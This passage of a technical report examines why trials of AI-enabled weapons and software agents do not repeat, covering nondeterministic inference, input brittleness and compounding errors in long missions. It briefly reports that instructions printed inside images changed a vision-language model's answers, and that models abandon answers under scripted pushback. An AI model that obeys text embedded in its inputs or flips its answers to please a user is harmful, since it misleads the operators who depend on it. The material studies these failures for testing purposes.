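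Suppose an interceptor's planner starts a new cycle every 100 milliseconds and uses the latest position the detector has reported (the figures in this example are invented). On most flights, the detector finishes 2 milliseconds before the cycle starts. On one flight, the processor is busy writing a log file, and the detector finishes 2 milliseconds after the cycle starts. The planner then uses the previous camera frame, which is 33 milliseconds older at 30 frames per second. At a closing speed of 40 meters per second, the distance to the target changes by 1.3 meters in that time. The order in which messages arrive can also change the result, even when the messages are the same. A tracking program that receives the radar report before the camera report may start a new track, but if the camera report arrives first, the program may attach it to an old track.

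A planner that searches for a better path until a deadline, then returns the best one it has found, adds to this variation. The number of candidates it examines depends on how fast the processor is running. If a cool processor gets through 400 candidates in the time allowed and a hot one through 340, and the best path is candidate 371, only the cool one finds it. This happens even if the planner examines the candidates in a fixed order. If the planner generates its candidates at random, a fixed seed would give the same list but would not guarantee that the planner gets equally far down it.

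Processors slow down when they overheat, so the weather can affect a planner even when it doesn't affect any sensor. Testers who record the air temperature but not the processor's speed may be unable to explain a difference between two flights on the same afternoon.

Similar effects occur in software agents, which use a language model to plan and then act through other programs. Hydari and Iqbal list timeouts as a source of variation, since an agent may retry a request that takes too long or fall back on another action. Setting a seed does not control whether a request times out.

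Developers can remove much of this variation by making the planner stop after a fixed number of candidates and by processing sensor messages in time-stamp order. But the fixed number has to suit the slowest case, so the planner skips candidates it could have examined on a cool day. Sorting by time stamp means waiting for late messages, and an interceptor in its last second of flight has little time to wait.

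### Which systems repeat

A small detector on fixed onboard hardware has the best chance of repeating bit for bit because it makes no random draws and processes one fixed-size picture at a time, with no one else's requests in its batch. If its kernels are deterministic, as they usually are, a saved picture will give the same score on every replay. This holds only on the same hardware and software. Thinking Machines Lab notes that a different GPU or software library version may return different digits, though each will return its own digits consistently. A manufacturer that changes the processor between the operational test and full production may therefore change the detector's decisions on pictures it decides by a very small margin, even if the parameters stay the same.

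A language model that plans missions from a shared server usually does not produce the same plan twice for the same input, because sampling, batching and timeouts all affect its output. Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stochastic CHAOS* that the provider may also replace the model without telling its users. Testers would then be comparing two different systems under one name.

A language model that runs alone on a vehicle's own computer, with greedy decoding and one request at a time, may well repeat its output because the batch never changes. But according to Thinking Machines Lab, the order in which the computer adds numbers can depend not only on batch size but also on how the software splits a long prompt and how much of the earlier text it has kept in memory. An operator who asks the same question fresh and then again in the middle of a long exchange has also changed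 the input, because the input includes the earlier exchange. Engineers have to check whether a particular installation repeats its output, but they need only saved inputs and no range time to do so.

### The cures and what they cost

Engineers can make the kernels add in the same order whatever the batch size. Thinking Machines Lab wrote such batch-invariant kernels, and when it repeated the Feynman experiment with them, all 1,000 answers were identical. The new kernels were slower. On a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the ordinary software, 55 seconds with the new kernels and 42 seconds after an improvement to one of them. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, a popular program for serving language models, built on these kernels to offer a deterministic mode.

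Gond and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft Research, tested that mode and found it reduced the server's output by 24% to 36%, depending on the workload. The slowdown is also hard to limit to the users who need deterministic answers. In one test, 11 ordinary requests together produced 931 tokens per second. When one of the 11 required a deterministic answer, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels, and the total fell to about 415.

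They proposed a method called verified speculation instead. The server generates text with the fast kernels, then replays it in windows of a fixed size so that the replay always adds numbers in the same order. If the replay matches, the server releases the text. If it differs at some token, the server keeps the replay's version of that token, discards everything after it, and resumes from there. In the test with 11 requests, the server produced a total of 911 tokens per second, almost the full speed. When every request had to be deterministic, it recomputed at most 11% of its tokens. The method works because the replay gives the same result every time. The replay need not be more accurate than the fast version, since both are valid roundings of the same calculation.

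Chu and colleagues reduced the checking further by replaying only the steps where the margin between the top two scores falls below a threshold, since the choice changes mostly when those scores are close. Their program restored identical answers on two models while checking 15% and 19% of the steps, and it roughly halved the delay that checking every step would add. A reasoning model, which has close scores more often, needed checks on almost half its steps. The researchers set each threshold by trying values until every answer in a calibration set matched, so they have no proof that steps with wider margins will never change. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty tested the same kind of threshold and report a case where a single change at an unusually wide margin forced the threshold up and raised the number of checks by a quarter.

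Calculating with more digits reduces the variation caused by rounding. In a run of 32,640 steps on one small model, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty counted 320 changed tokens in bfloat16, 45 in another 16-bit format that keeps three more binary digits, and none in 32-bit. They estimated that 32-bit needs about twice the memory and computation. Yuan and colleagues propose LayerCast, which stores the parameters in 16 bits but calculates in 32, so it saves memory but not computation. Rounding still occurs at 32 bits, and in Yuan and colleagues' experiments accuracy still varied by a fraction of a percentage point on some of the longer tests.

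A further approach leaves the arithmetic alone and changes the model so that fewer decisions are close. To the error that training reduces, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty added a penalty,

max(0, *m* − (score of the top token − score of the runner-up)),

which is zero when the lead is at least *m* and grows as the lead shrinks. They set *m* at twice the largest disturbance that batching normally caused, because rounding can lower the leader and raise the runner-up at the same time. Compared with ordinary training on the same mathematics questions, the share of answers that differed between a run alone and a run in a batch fell from 53.8% to 38.1%. The method costs nothing when the model is in use, but accuracy fell by 2.9 points, from 35.9% to 33.1%.

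The method also didn't make the model deterministic. The remaining changes happened at the same narrow margins, only less often. The benefit vanished on programming questions, which this training had not included, and the method was tested only on small models. For a weapon, an improvement limited to conditions that resemble the training data would help least in the conditions testers worry about most.

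All of these methods address rounding and batching, not late sensor messages or camera images that are never exactly the same twice. On a vehicle they can make timing worse, because slower arithmetic means the planner can consider fewer candidates before its deadline. They also don't make answers more correct. With batch-invariant kernels and greedy decoding, a model that answers a prompt wrongly will give the same wrong answer every time.

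### The case against forcing determinism

Thinking Machines Lab treats variation between identical requests as a bug to fix, but Joshi and colleagues argue that a language model defines a probability distribution over answers, which a single answer per prompt hides. They report that models that looked perfectly reliable in single deterministic runs failed at substantial rates under repeated sampling with reworded prompts, and that rare dangerous answers appeared only in these repeated tests. They distinguish bitwise determinism (identical output every time), distributional reproducibility (outcomes keep the same frequencies) and semantic stability (the meaning holds even if the wording changes), and want developers to put the last two ahead of the first.

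In the customer-service example, the program refuses the request 1.9% of the time at a temperature of 1. With greedy decoding it always looks up the order, so no number of greedy runs would reveal the refusals, while a hundred sampled runs would have about an 85% chance of showing at least one. If the refusal were a forbidden maneuver, the planner would pass a test with greedy decoding but make the maneuver about once in fifty decisions when fielded with sampling on.

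Joshi and colleagues' argument is much weaker against batch-invariant kernels, which don't stop a model from sampling. A tester can run such a model with a thousand different seeds, see the spread of its answers, and then reproduce any one of them exactly to find out what went wrong. Variation from batching is less useful because it depends on how busy the server was and mainly affects decisions that were already close, which makes it a poor sample of what the model might do. The harm they describe comes from switching sampling off and trusting a single run, and a program can avoid it by testing at the sampling temperature it intends to field.

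## Sensitivity to small changes in the input

Even if engineers make a model give the same answer every time to the same saved picture, its decisions may still vary between flights on a test range. The camera takes a new picture on every flight, and a difference too small for a person to see can change a learned model's decision.

### Why the picture never repeats

Suppose again that a crew flies the same intercept twice, ten minutes apart (all figures here are invented). The interceptor's camera is 640 pixels wide and covers 40 degrees, or 16 pixels per degree. The target is a half-meter drone 100 meters away, so it is about five pixels wide in the image. If the drone hovers one meter farther left on the second flight, its image shifts nine pixels, nearly twice its width. The sun has moved 2.5 degrees, so the highlights on the airframe are in different places. A vibration that tilts the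 camera by a tenth of a degree during the exposure blurs the target by about a pixel and a half, and dust from the launch lowers the contrast.

Testers can hang the target from a mast and fly at the same hour each day, but they can't remove the camera's own noise. *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices* (Cidon, Pergament et al., 2020) describes two photos of a water bottle, taken one second apart with a phone that nobody touched between the shots. The photos look the same to the naked eye, but a small image classifier labeled one "water bottle" and the other "bubble".

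The Department of Defense guidebook on testing artificial intelligence defines brittleness as the tendency of very small changes in operational inputs to produce sharply different outputs. It attributes the "practical irreproducibility" of tests to this property. Restoring the range, weather and target type reproduces the conditions that matter to a rocket motor, but not the exact input values the model receives. Briefing slides on the guidebook from CSIAC (2025), a defense department information center, describe some of these input changes as undetectable, which means testers can't control or log them.

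### Margin, slope and the chance of a flip

How often such differences change a decision depends on the margin and the spread of the score. A classifier typically computes a raw score and then converts it to a number between 0 and 1. The decision point is often zero on the raw scale, which converts to 0.5. A picture with a raw score of 0.5 then has a margin of 0.5 and a converted score of about 0.62.

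Now change the picture slightly. If the *i*-th of its *n* numbers changes by δᵢ, the raw score changes by approximately

*g*₁δ₁ + *g*₂δ₂ + … + *g*ₙδₙ,

where *g*ᵢ is the local slope, the amount by which the score moves per unit of change in that number. If the changes are independent random noise with standard deviation σ, the score varies with standard deviation

*s* = σ √(*g*₁² + … + *g*ₙ²).

The 640 by 480 color picture has 921,600 numbers. If each has a slope of 0.0004 and noise of one brightness step out of 256, *s* is 0.0004 times the square root of 921,600, or about 0.4. No viewer would notice noise that faint, but its effects on the score accumulate over the whole picture.

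The decision flips when the noise moves the score by more than the margin *m* in the wrong direction. For noise that follows a bell curve, the chance of this is

P(flip) = Φ(−*m* / *s*),

where Φ(*t*) is the share of a bell curve that lies below *t* standard deviations from its center. With a margin of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.4, the decision flips with probability Φ(−1.25), or about 11%.

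| Margin | Standard deviation 0.2 | Standard deviation 0.4 | Standard deviation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 16% | 31% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 0.6% | 11% | 27% |
| 1.0 | under 0.001% | 0.6% | 11% |

If one such decision determines the outcome of each trial, two trials of a weapon with an 11% flip rate will give different results about 20% of the time. Over ten trials, the weapon has a 67% chance of failing at least once, even if no part is faulty and its software uses no random numbers. Doubling the margin to 1.0 cuts the flip rate to 0.6%, so a modest change in the background can determine whether a weapon looks perfectly repeatable.

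*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) used the same relationship in reverse. It took the noise level at which a classifier errs 1% of the time on a picture, predicted from it how far the picture lies from the decision boundary, and compared the prediction with the distance to the nearest error found by search. The two distances were close for most test pictures on several networks. However, the noise was artificial and independent from pixel to pixel, whereas a shadow changes thousands of neighboring pixels together, and the score may be far more sensitive to that pattern than to random noise. Testers can avoid this problem by measuring *s* directly, which requires only the logged scores from repeated approaches.

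They also need to know which differences last for a whole flight. Sensor noise changes with every frame. A detector that misses 11% of frames independently would miss three in a row about once in 850 tries, and tracking software can bridge shorter gaps. *Albireo* (2026), a framework for detecting objects in video on small computers, calls a brief miss "detector flicker" and continues a recently confident track through at most two missed frames. Low sun or a dust cloud lasts for the whole approach, so misses tend to occur together and leave the tracker without recent detections to work from.

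### Pockets of failure inside the envelope

The flip formula assumes that the slope stays constant around a picture, which is reasonable only for very small changes. Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025), in *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model that answers questions about pictures, whether a photograph showed two monarch butterflies. It answered yes. When they shifted the photograph two pixels to the left, it answered no, and the answer kept changing at other small shifts. The model's probability for "yes" jumped by large amounts instead of staying near 0.5, so a wide margin at one position did not ensure the same answer at the next.

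Many vision networks divide an image into blocks or keep only every second value as they process it, which probably contributes to this sensitivity. A target five pixels wide may fall inside one block on one flight and straddle two on the next. The score therefore changes with the target's position, and at some positions it falls on the wrong side of the decision threshold.

Sensitivity to small changes can cause failures inside the performance envelope, not only at its edges. Suppose an interceptor finds a drone flying at 40 or 60 meters but loses it between 47 and 50 meters, where the top of the tree line is behind it. A tester who knows only about the successes at 40 and 60 meters would assume that the interceptor also works at 48, an assumption that would be correct for a shell. If such failures occur in 5% of the conditions, ten trials at randomly chosen conditions have a 60% chance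 of missing all of them.

Developers can unintentionally make a system more sensitive to small changes in its input. Koopman, Kane and Black warn in *Nondeterministic Behavior and Legibility in Autonomous Vehicle Validation* that a system can over-fit to a fixed test. One proposed countermeasure is to vary the test cases at random, but the variation has to cover everything relevant. Changing only the geometry of an encounter, for example, probably won't reveal that a classifier has learned the appearance of one particular test range.

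For these reasons the guidebook recommends measuring average and worst-case performance separately. Ordinary statistical test designs may be adequate for the average. For the worst case, it proposes search methods that use each result to choose the next test, in order to find failures "lurking between the design points of a traditional test plan". The automated tools for this kind of search need an accredited simulation, because finding a pocket three meters high would take thousands of intercepts, too many to fly.

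### How often near-identical pictures change the answer

Experiments on civilian image models give a sense of the scale. *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?* (Shankar, Dave et al., 2019) tested 45 classifiers on 3,139 video frames and up to ten frames on either side of each, about 0.3 seconds in each direction. Four experts first removed every neighboring frame that did not look similar to the original. A classifier got credit for a set of frames only if it classified all of them correctly. Median accuracy fell by 16 percentage points on one collection of videos and 10 on the other. For three detectors, which must also locate the object, the standard score out of 100 fell by a median of 14 points.

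Those figures are higher than a tester would see when comparing two trials, since the worst of about twenty frames is a harsher standard than one repeat. They also describe models from 2019. Rosenfeld and colleagues' newer results cover both the worst case and a single repeat. They applied 27 mild changes to each picture, including small shifts, cropping and slight rescaling, and switched sampling off. On the first 560 pictures of a test set, shifts of up to 16 pixels changed GPT-4o's answer at least once for 19% of the pictures, and Gemini 2.0 Flash's for 17%. A single shift changed the answer about 8% and 7% of the time, respectively, which is the better guide to a repeated trial. Rounding on the providers' servers may have caused some of these changes, and newer models have since replaced both systems.

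Average accuracy does not show much of this variation. Cidon and colleagues mounted five phones in front of a screen in a darkened room, showed them 1,537 pictures of bottles and bags, and ran the same frozen classifier on the photos. Accuracy was between 59% and 64% on every phone, but for 14% to 17% of the pictures, the classifier labeled at least one phone's photo correctly and another's incorrectly. Much of the difference came from image processing and compression, and the phones' processors and operating systems were not a significant cause. When the same raw photos were saved at three compression qualities, 7.6% were labeled correctly at some qualities and incorrectly at others. A manufacturer that replaces a camera's image-processing chip between test and production could therefore change which shots succeed without changing the average success rate.

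Newer models show the same masking. In *VLM-RobustBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that combine images and text, low-severity image damage changed 1.8% of answers on a general question set from right to wrong and 1.1% from wrong to right, so most of the changes canceled out in overall accuracy. At high severity, 6.3% of answers changed from right to wrong and 1.8% from wrong to right.

Models' labels are even less stable on drone footage. *Understanding Temporal Semantic Stability in Open-Vocabulary UAV Perception through Metric 3D Fusion* (2026) compared the labels that models gave to each pixel in consecutive sampled frames, and found that between 16% and 29% of them changed, depending on the model. Camera movement explains some of this, but correcting for it in one model reduced the average across five scenes only from 30% to 26%. A drone would not necessarily lose its target that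 often, since the label changes may cluster in background that doesn't matter to the mission.

### What makes a target fragile

Changing an object's size affects detectors more than changing its position. *ContextShift* (2026) edited photographs by moving, shrinking, enlarging or rotating an object and ran several detectors on them. Moving the object reduced the number of detections by 9%, while shrinking it roughly doubled the number of missed objects. On a test range, a drone that starts its run slightly farther away appears smaller, so the run may be a different test even though the same drone is listed in the log.

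*Robust Onion* (2026) found a similar pattern when it added noise to pictures for open-vocabulary detectors, which look for whatever object a user describes in words. Noise impaired detection of large objects less than of small ones, and almost all the detectors were highly robust when a picture contained only one object. Robustness scores were nearly twice as high on a collection made up largely of such easy pictures as on two harder collections. A test event with one large target against an empty background could similarly make an interceptor look more robust than it is.

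Changes in light and air can affect detectors abruptly. In *AegisBench*, Vinaykumar and Kamasani (2026) tested three detectors of different designs on search-and-rescue pictures taken from drones. They simulated nine effects, such as dust, glare, blur and low light, each at three severities. They set each detector's confidence threshold on clear pictures and kept it fixed, as a crew in the field would have to. All three detectors found nobody in a simulated dim dusk with about a twentieth of the original light. On 300 real night pictures taken from drones, they found 2 of 759 people. Heavy rain reduced their detections by at most 11% on one of the two picture sets.

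These differences are larger than those between two flights on one afternoon, but the results show how poorly a log entry may predict performance. Simulated smoke and dust reduced the contrast of the pictures almost equally, yet one detector still found 39% of the people through the smoke and only 6% through the dust. Testers who record "reduced visibility" for both would see a large unexplained difference. The pictures would also give an operator no sign of the failures, because a frame in which the detector misses everyone looks like an empty frame. The paper is a preprint by authors at a high school in Texas, who have released their code and per-condition results.

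### Wording as input

For a language model, the equivalent of a two-pixel shift is a change in wording. When Rosenfeld and colleagues reworded the butterfly question as "Does the image show two monarch butterflies?", the answer changed from yes to no, although the picture was the same. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) explains such changes with a Taylor expansion, which is also the basis of the slope formula above. The expansion treats the model as a function and approximates how much a small change in its input changes the output.

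*Framing Matters* (2026) compared plain paraphrases, its noise baseline, with versions that framed the same decision differently. Averaged across models, value-laden retellings changed the decision 21 percentage points more often than paraphrases did, while more vivid storytelling added almost nothing. If two officers brief a mission planner on the same situation, and one calls a truck "suspicious" while the other calls it "parked", they might get different plans. Reading every prompt from a script removes that variation from the test event but not from the field.

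Operators may also question a model's answer. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) replayed a question, the model's answer and one scripted line of pushback, and compared each replay with a copy that lacked the line. They made about 760,000 replays on eleven frontier models. The pushback changed answers several times more often near a model's decision boundary, as the margin formula would predict. Yet questions on which the model was certain still accounted for about half of the total effect in the most affected cases, so screening for close decisions would catch only part of the problem. A user's objection is new information, however, so a changed answer is not always an error, and some of the changes were corrections.

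### The Air Force's target-recognition trial

In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence officer, described a trial of an experimental target-recognition program. According to the Defense One report *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program first had to find one surface-to-surface missile viewed at a slant, then several missiles in data from a different sensor that looked almost straight down. Simpson said that the program was right perhaps 25% of the time but its confidence was 90%, and he blamed the training data.

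The report calls the change "a subtle tweak", but the sensor, the viewing angle and the number of targets all changed at once. The trial is therefore evidence about a model outside its training conditions, not about two nearly identical trials. The confidence figure is still relevant to repeatability. This program's high confidence would have misled testers who used it as a measure of margin, because a model can be far from its decision point and on the wrong side of it. Such an error would probably repeat. Several trials from directly overhead might have produced the same wrong answer, and testers who looked only for disagreement between trials would have missed it.

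### Natural variation and deliberate attack

Much of the research on sensitivity concerns adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered on purpose to cause an error. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter of the study for the Air Force, also covers accidental causes such as dirt on a sensor, fog, or a software update that changes a sensor's output. The slope formula shows why deliberate and accidental changes need different tests.

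In the invented picture with 921,600 numbers, random noise of one brightness step raises the score at some pixels and lowers it at others. These effects mostly cancel, leaving a typical change of about 0.4. An attacker who knows the slopes can use up a margin of 0.5 by changing about 1,250 of the numbers by one step each in the harmful direction. Ford and colleagues give a comparable calculation for small pictures of 3,072 numbers. If a simple linear model errs on 1% of pictures with a certain amount of noise, a typical noisy picture is 5.54 units from the original, but the nearest error is only 0.23 units from the original.

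Repeated trials under a stated condition can estimate how often natural variation causes a failure, but there is no such rate when an enemy chooses the input. A weapon that succeeds in 95% of ordinary trials may fail nearly every time against a painted pattern. Rosenfeld and colleagues came across a crude version of this when they printed short instructions, such as a command to answer "No", in red near the middle of pictures. The instructions changed GPT-4o's answer at least once for 92% of the pictures, compared with 19% for small shifts. Red teams, which play the enemy, have to look for such weaknesses, and the failures they cause should not count toward the weapon's success rate for ordinary conditions.

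### Whether more training data solves the problem

There is good evidence for part of what many developers believe, which is that brittleness comes from too little data and that larger models trained on more varied pictures will outgrow it. Cidon and colleagues cut the instability between phones by up to 75% by adding noise or photos from several phones to the training. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, used an artificial visual task to approximate unlimited training data. Ordinary errors were then confined to the true boundary between the classes, where people also found the pictures hard, but adversarial errors remained almost everywhere.

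How much additional training data helps depends on whether the data match the variation in the field. Shankar and colleagues trained a standard classifier further on video frames. Its accuracy on the original frames of one collection rose from 67.5% to 80.8%, but the drop in accuracy on the worst neighboring frame stayed at 15 points. On the other collection, the drop shrank from 13 points to 9. When Vinaykumar and Kamasani trained their detectors on milder darkness, the detectors recovered 6 to 19 percentage points of detections in the simulated dusk but did somewhat worse under other conditions. The training did not help on the real night pictures.

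Larger models are not reliably less sensitive either. Within one family of models in *VLM-RobustBench*, the versions with 4, 8 and 30 billion parameters changed right answers to wrong ones at rates of 3.7%, 4.5% and 3.7% on one question set. On a harder set, the rate rose with size, from 2.4% to 4.2%. *Who Flips?* (2026) measured how often language models abandon an answer when given a counterargument, and found that larger models were steadier within a family but not across families. The rates differed by as much as 80 percentage points between models, so the choice of model may matter more than its size.

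Some researchers try to make a trained model more stable without retraining it. *Looks the Same, Answers Differently* (2026) describes a method that suppresses the internal patterns associated with flips while the model writes its answer. The method beat the best alternative by an average of 2.8 points on a score that combines keeping right answers and recovering lost ones. It needs separate calibration for each setting, which is a drawback for a weapon that may encounter haze, vibration and glare in one flight.

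Military developers are also short of the data that the optimistic case requires. According to Defense One's report on the Air Force trial, pedestrians and streetlights are easier to photograph from every angle than Chinese or Russian missiles. The armed forces may have many overhead images of a target but almost none from the side, and synthetic images introduce the simulator's errors. Even with ideal data, cases near the true boundary would remain hard. An image of a drone five pixels wide in front of a moving branch may not contain enough information for a person to recognize the drone, and a model given such images will still detect it on some flights and miss it on others.

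## Divergence over the course of a mission

A missed detection in flight changes where the interceptor goes, which affects the pictures that follow. Engineers call a system closed-loop when its actions affect its later inputs in this way. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes the loop as observing, orienting, deciding and acting, and counts the absence of a human in continuous control as a key challenge for testers, since the system has to run through the loop by itself. A small difference between two flights may grow or shrink, depending on how the loop responds.

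### Growth and feedback

A broom balanced on a palm falls faster the farther it leans. Many unsteady systems behave this way while the differences are small, so that the gap between two runs grows in proportion to its size:

d(t) = d₀ · exp(λt),

where d₀ is the gap at the start, *t* is the time in seconds and λ is the growth rate. Suppose two flights of an interceptor start 1 cm apart and λ is 0.5 per second (the figures here are invented). The gap doubles every 1.4 seconds. It is 12 cm after 5 seconds and about 1.5 m after 10, which is three times the width of a half-meter target drone. Careful preparation buys little. If the crew positions the interceptor ten times more precisely, the gap still reaches 1.5 m, only 4.6 seconds later.

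Guidance counteracts this growth. If the gap would grow at a rate *a* without steering, and the controller removes it at a rate *k*, then λ = *a* − *k*. With *a* at 0.5 and *k* at 1, λ is −0.5, and the same 1 cm gap shrinks to less than 0.1 mm in 10 seconds. This is why guided missiles launched at slightly different angles can still arrive at the same point.

Feedback needs a current measurement. If the interceptor loses its lock 3 seconds before impact while it is 10 cm off course, the controller can no longer correct the error, which reaches 45 cm at the old growth rate. That could turn a hit on the center of the drone into a near miss. Delayed measurements also cause errors, because the controller responds to an error that has already changed. For a simple controller on a vehicle with no drift of its own, the error swings wider and wider once *k* times the delay exceeds about 1.57. At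 a *k* of 5 per second, the camera, detector and motors together can therefore take no more than about 0.3 seconds.

The formula stops applying when the system must choose between separate routes. If a tree stands between the interceptor and its target, a difference of a millimeter can determine whether the planner goes left or right, and the two flights are soon meters apart regardless of λ. Feedback then keeps each flight on its own route. If both routes lead to the target, guidance may bring the flights together again at the end. If the route on the right puts the target in front of branches, the interceptor on that flight may lose track of it.

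### Twenty steps in a row

*Test and Evaluation of Autonomy for Air Platforms* (Livermore and Leonard, 2020), a handbook for Air Force testers, breaks a mission into tasks. For example, a fighter sent to suppress enemy air defenses has to jam a radar, and may also have to refuel in the air and fly in formation. If a mission requires all *n* of its steps to succeed, and each succeeds independently with probability *p*, the mission succeeds with probability *pⁿ*. Twenty steps at 98% each give a 67% chance of success. At 99% each, a 69-step mission is more likely to fail than succeed.

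Repeatability falls along with the success rate. Two attempts at a single step with a 98% success rate agree 96% of the time, but two attempts at the twenty-step mission agree only 56% of the time. A developer who tests each step separately and finds it highly repeatable may still have a mission with low repeatability.

This calculation assumes that the system cannot recover from a failed step. If it detects and repairs a share *r* of its failed steps, the effective success rate of a step becomes *p* + (1 − *p*)*r*. Repairing half of the failures raises the success rate of the twenty-step mission from 67% to 82%, and repairing nine in ten raises it to 96%.

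Correlation between steps also affects mission success. Suppose every step succeeds in nine flights out of ten, but in the tenth a low sun cuts the success rate of each step to 80%. The average over all steps is still 98%, but the mission now succeeds about 90% of the time because the failures are concentrated in a few flights. Correlation can also lower the success rate, when a first error makes the system less able to recover. A drone that misjudges its own position may misplace every target it sees afterwards, and the sightings that should have exposed the error then seem to confirm it.

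Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, compared the formula with data from ten openly available language models working as software agents. They ran 396 tasks three times in each of two set-ups, for 23,392 runs in all. In the standard set-up, average success fell from 76% on tasks that take a person up to five minutes to 52% on tasks that take two hours or more. They concluded that success falls faster than it would if steps were independent, because an agent that has made an error tends to persist in it. For one model that succeeded on 76% of short tasks, they predicted 33% success on long tasks, treating these as four times as long, and observed 22%.

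Their full results give weaker support. Across all ten models, the same calculation puts two below the prediction on long tasks and eight above it, although six fell below it on medium tasks. Long tasks may also contain harder steps, which would produce a shortfall even without correlation between steps. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, treats the independent-step formula as a useful baseline but not a confirmed law. It describes runs that tend to either go fine or derail badly, and researchers can't yet reliably predict what triggers a derailment.

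Khanal and colleagues show more clearly that the number of decisions in a task affects performance more than its duration does. As tasks got longer, average scores with partial credit fell from 0.90 to 0.44 on software work but only from 0.74 to 0.71 on document work. Document work that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need four to eight actions from an agent, while software work of the same length needs 15 to 25. If the pattern carries over to vehicles, a two-hour patrol with few decisions could be more repeatable than a two-minute engagement with many.

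### Why recovery often fails

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, traced the errors in 95 failed runs of systems of cooperating language-model agents. The error typically entered 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, but in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. Something flagged a problem in 31% of all the runs, but no response removed the error.

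Because the sample contains only failures, it shows how failures unfold but not how often agents repair their mistakes and succeed. The annotator was also a language model, though its instructions required it to cite a specific step for each finding.

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) likewise reports that agents seldom recover from a first mistake and rarely detect it. The paper argues that developers should therefore focus more on catching the first error than on making errors rarer. In the formula, repairing half the failures of a step that succeeds 98% of the time has the same effect as raising its success rate to 99%. The choice depends on which is easier and on whether the mission leaves time for a repair. Some of the interceptors at Fort Benning missed and then hit on a later attempt, but a missile that flies past its target usually cannot try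 again.

### Other vehicles, the opponent and the crew

Four cooperating drones have six distances between them, and if each sends one report, the reports can arrive in 24 different orders. Eight drones have 28 distances and 40,320 possible orders. A test card, the crew's instruction sheet for a trial, can set the starting positions but not how all the distances and the report order develop. Because each drone reacts to the others, a late turn by one changes the input to the rest.

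*Transforming the Testing and Evaluation of Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2024), by researchers at the US National Security Agency, argues that as the number of vehicles grows, it becomes unrealistic to expect a scenario to repeat with the same quantitative results. It attributes this to background noise, communication delays, errors in relative position and the order of commands. It also predicts that vehicles in one group will receive software updates at different times, so testers might launch several builds at once. The paper reasons from how such systems work and doesn't compare repeated swarm flights, so it doesn't show how large the variation would be. It proposes a shared digital ledger in which each vehicle records its messages, position and internal state, so that testers can at least reconstruct the order of events.

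Using more vehicles does not necessarily make a mission's result less repeatable. Like missiles fired in pairs, several interceptors sent at one target are more likely to stop it than one is, even if their flights differ widely. But this gain depends on the interceptors missing independently, which is doubtful when they all use the same frozen model, because glare that blinds one detector may blind the others.

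An adaptive opponent adds another kind of variation. If a pilot flying the target drone sees the interceptor approach from the left, the pilot may turn earlier on the next trial. The second trial is then against a better opponent and isn't a repeat of the first. Testers can script the target's route, which makes the trials more alike but removes the enemy's reactions from the test. A rule such as "turn when the interceptor is 50 meters away" is only a partial solution. The time and place of the turn still depend on the interceptor's path, so any difference between two interceptor flights also affects the target's flight.

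The operators also learn, tire and make different corrections. Livermore and Leonard point out that Air Force testers have traditionally tested the aircraft and assumed that the pilot is properly trained. An autonomous function takes over part of the pilot's work, so they advise testers to adapt methods from pilot training. Variation that testers used to attribute to a person, and reduce by choosing experienced crews, then becomes part of the weapon's performance.

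### Agents that repeat the same task

Flying one mission hundreds of times would cost too much, but researchers can do the equivalent with software agents. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran three openly available models on 500 programming problems in twelve configurations, ten times each, for 60,000 attempts in all. Within a configuration, the best run solved 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points more of the problems than the worst. Setting the temperature to zero did not eliminate this variation.

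Those figures are averages over 500 problems, and results on a single problem vary far more. In one configuration, the agent solved 34% of the problems on a typical attempt. Given five attempts, it solved 53% of them at least once and 16% every time, so it had mixed results on 37%. A weapons trial is more like a single problem than an average of 500, so a steady overall score would give little reassurance to a tester who can run only one trial.

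When Bjarnason and colleagues compared pairs of runs, the first difference always fell within the first 1% of the text. In one pair at temperature zero, the model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens. From the 94th, the model planned in one run to search for a particular piece of code, and in the other to check the source code more generally. In the first run, it searched a single file, put its change in the wrong place and failed. In the second, it searched a whole directory and succeeded.

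*SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on office software, includes an expense-reimbursement task on which one Qwen model scored 0.80 in its first run and 0.10 in its third. A Gemini model scored 0.10 twice and then 0.70. The Doubao model was consistent but performed poorly, scoring 0.10 in all three runs.

Khanal and colleagues found the same effect on a larger scale. Their four strongest models varied more on long tasks than on short ones, while the weakest varied less because it failed almost every time. The strong models varied more mainly because their success rate fell from above 90% on short tasks toward 50% on long ones, and repeated trials agree least at 50%. Khanal and colleagues call the extra variation a sign of capability and advise users to prefer models that combine it with high success. That advice is misguided for a weapon, because a buyer should want success without the variation.

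More capable models have not solved the problem so far. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task of two test sets. For a task with success rate *p*, they measured the consistency of outcomes as

(2*p* − 1)²,

which is 1 when the agent always succeeds or always fails and 0 when it succeeds half the time. The chance that two trials agree is this number plus one, divided by two. Consistency remained low across all the models, and smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so. The researchers suggest that a larger model knows more ways to solve a task and so has more ways to differ from itself.

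*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) compared six models and found that ambiguous instructions reduced consistency more than the choice of model did. According to *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026), clear instructions improve reliability, but runs can still differ because the agent may choose a different plan each time.

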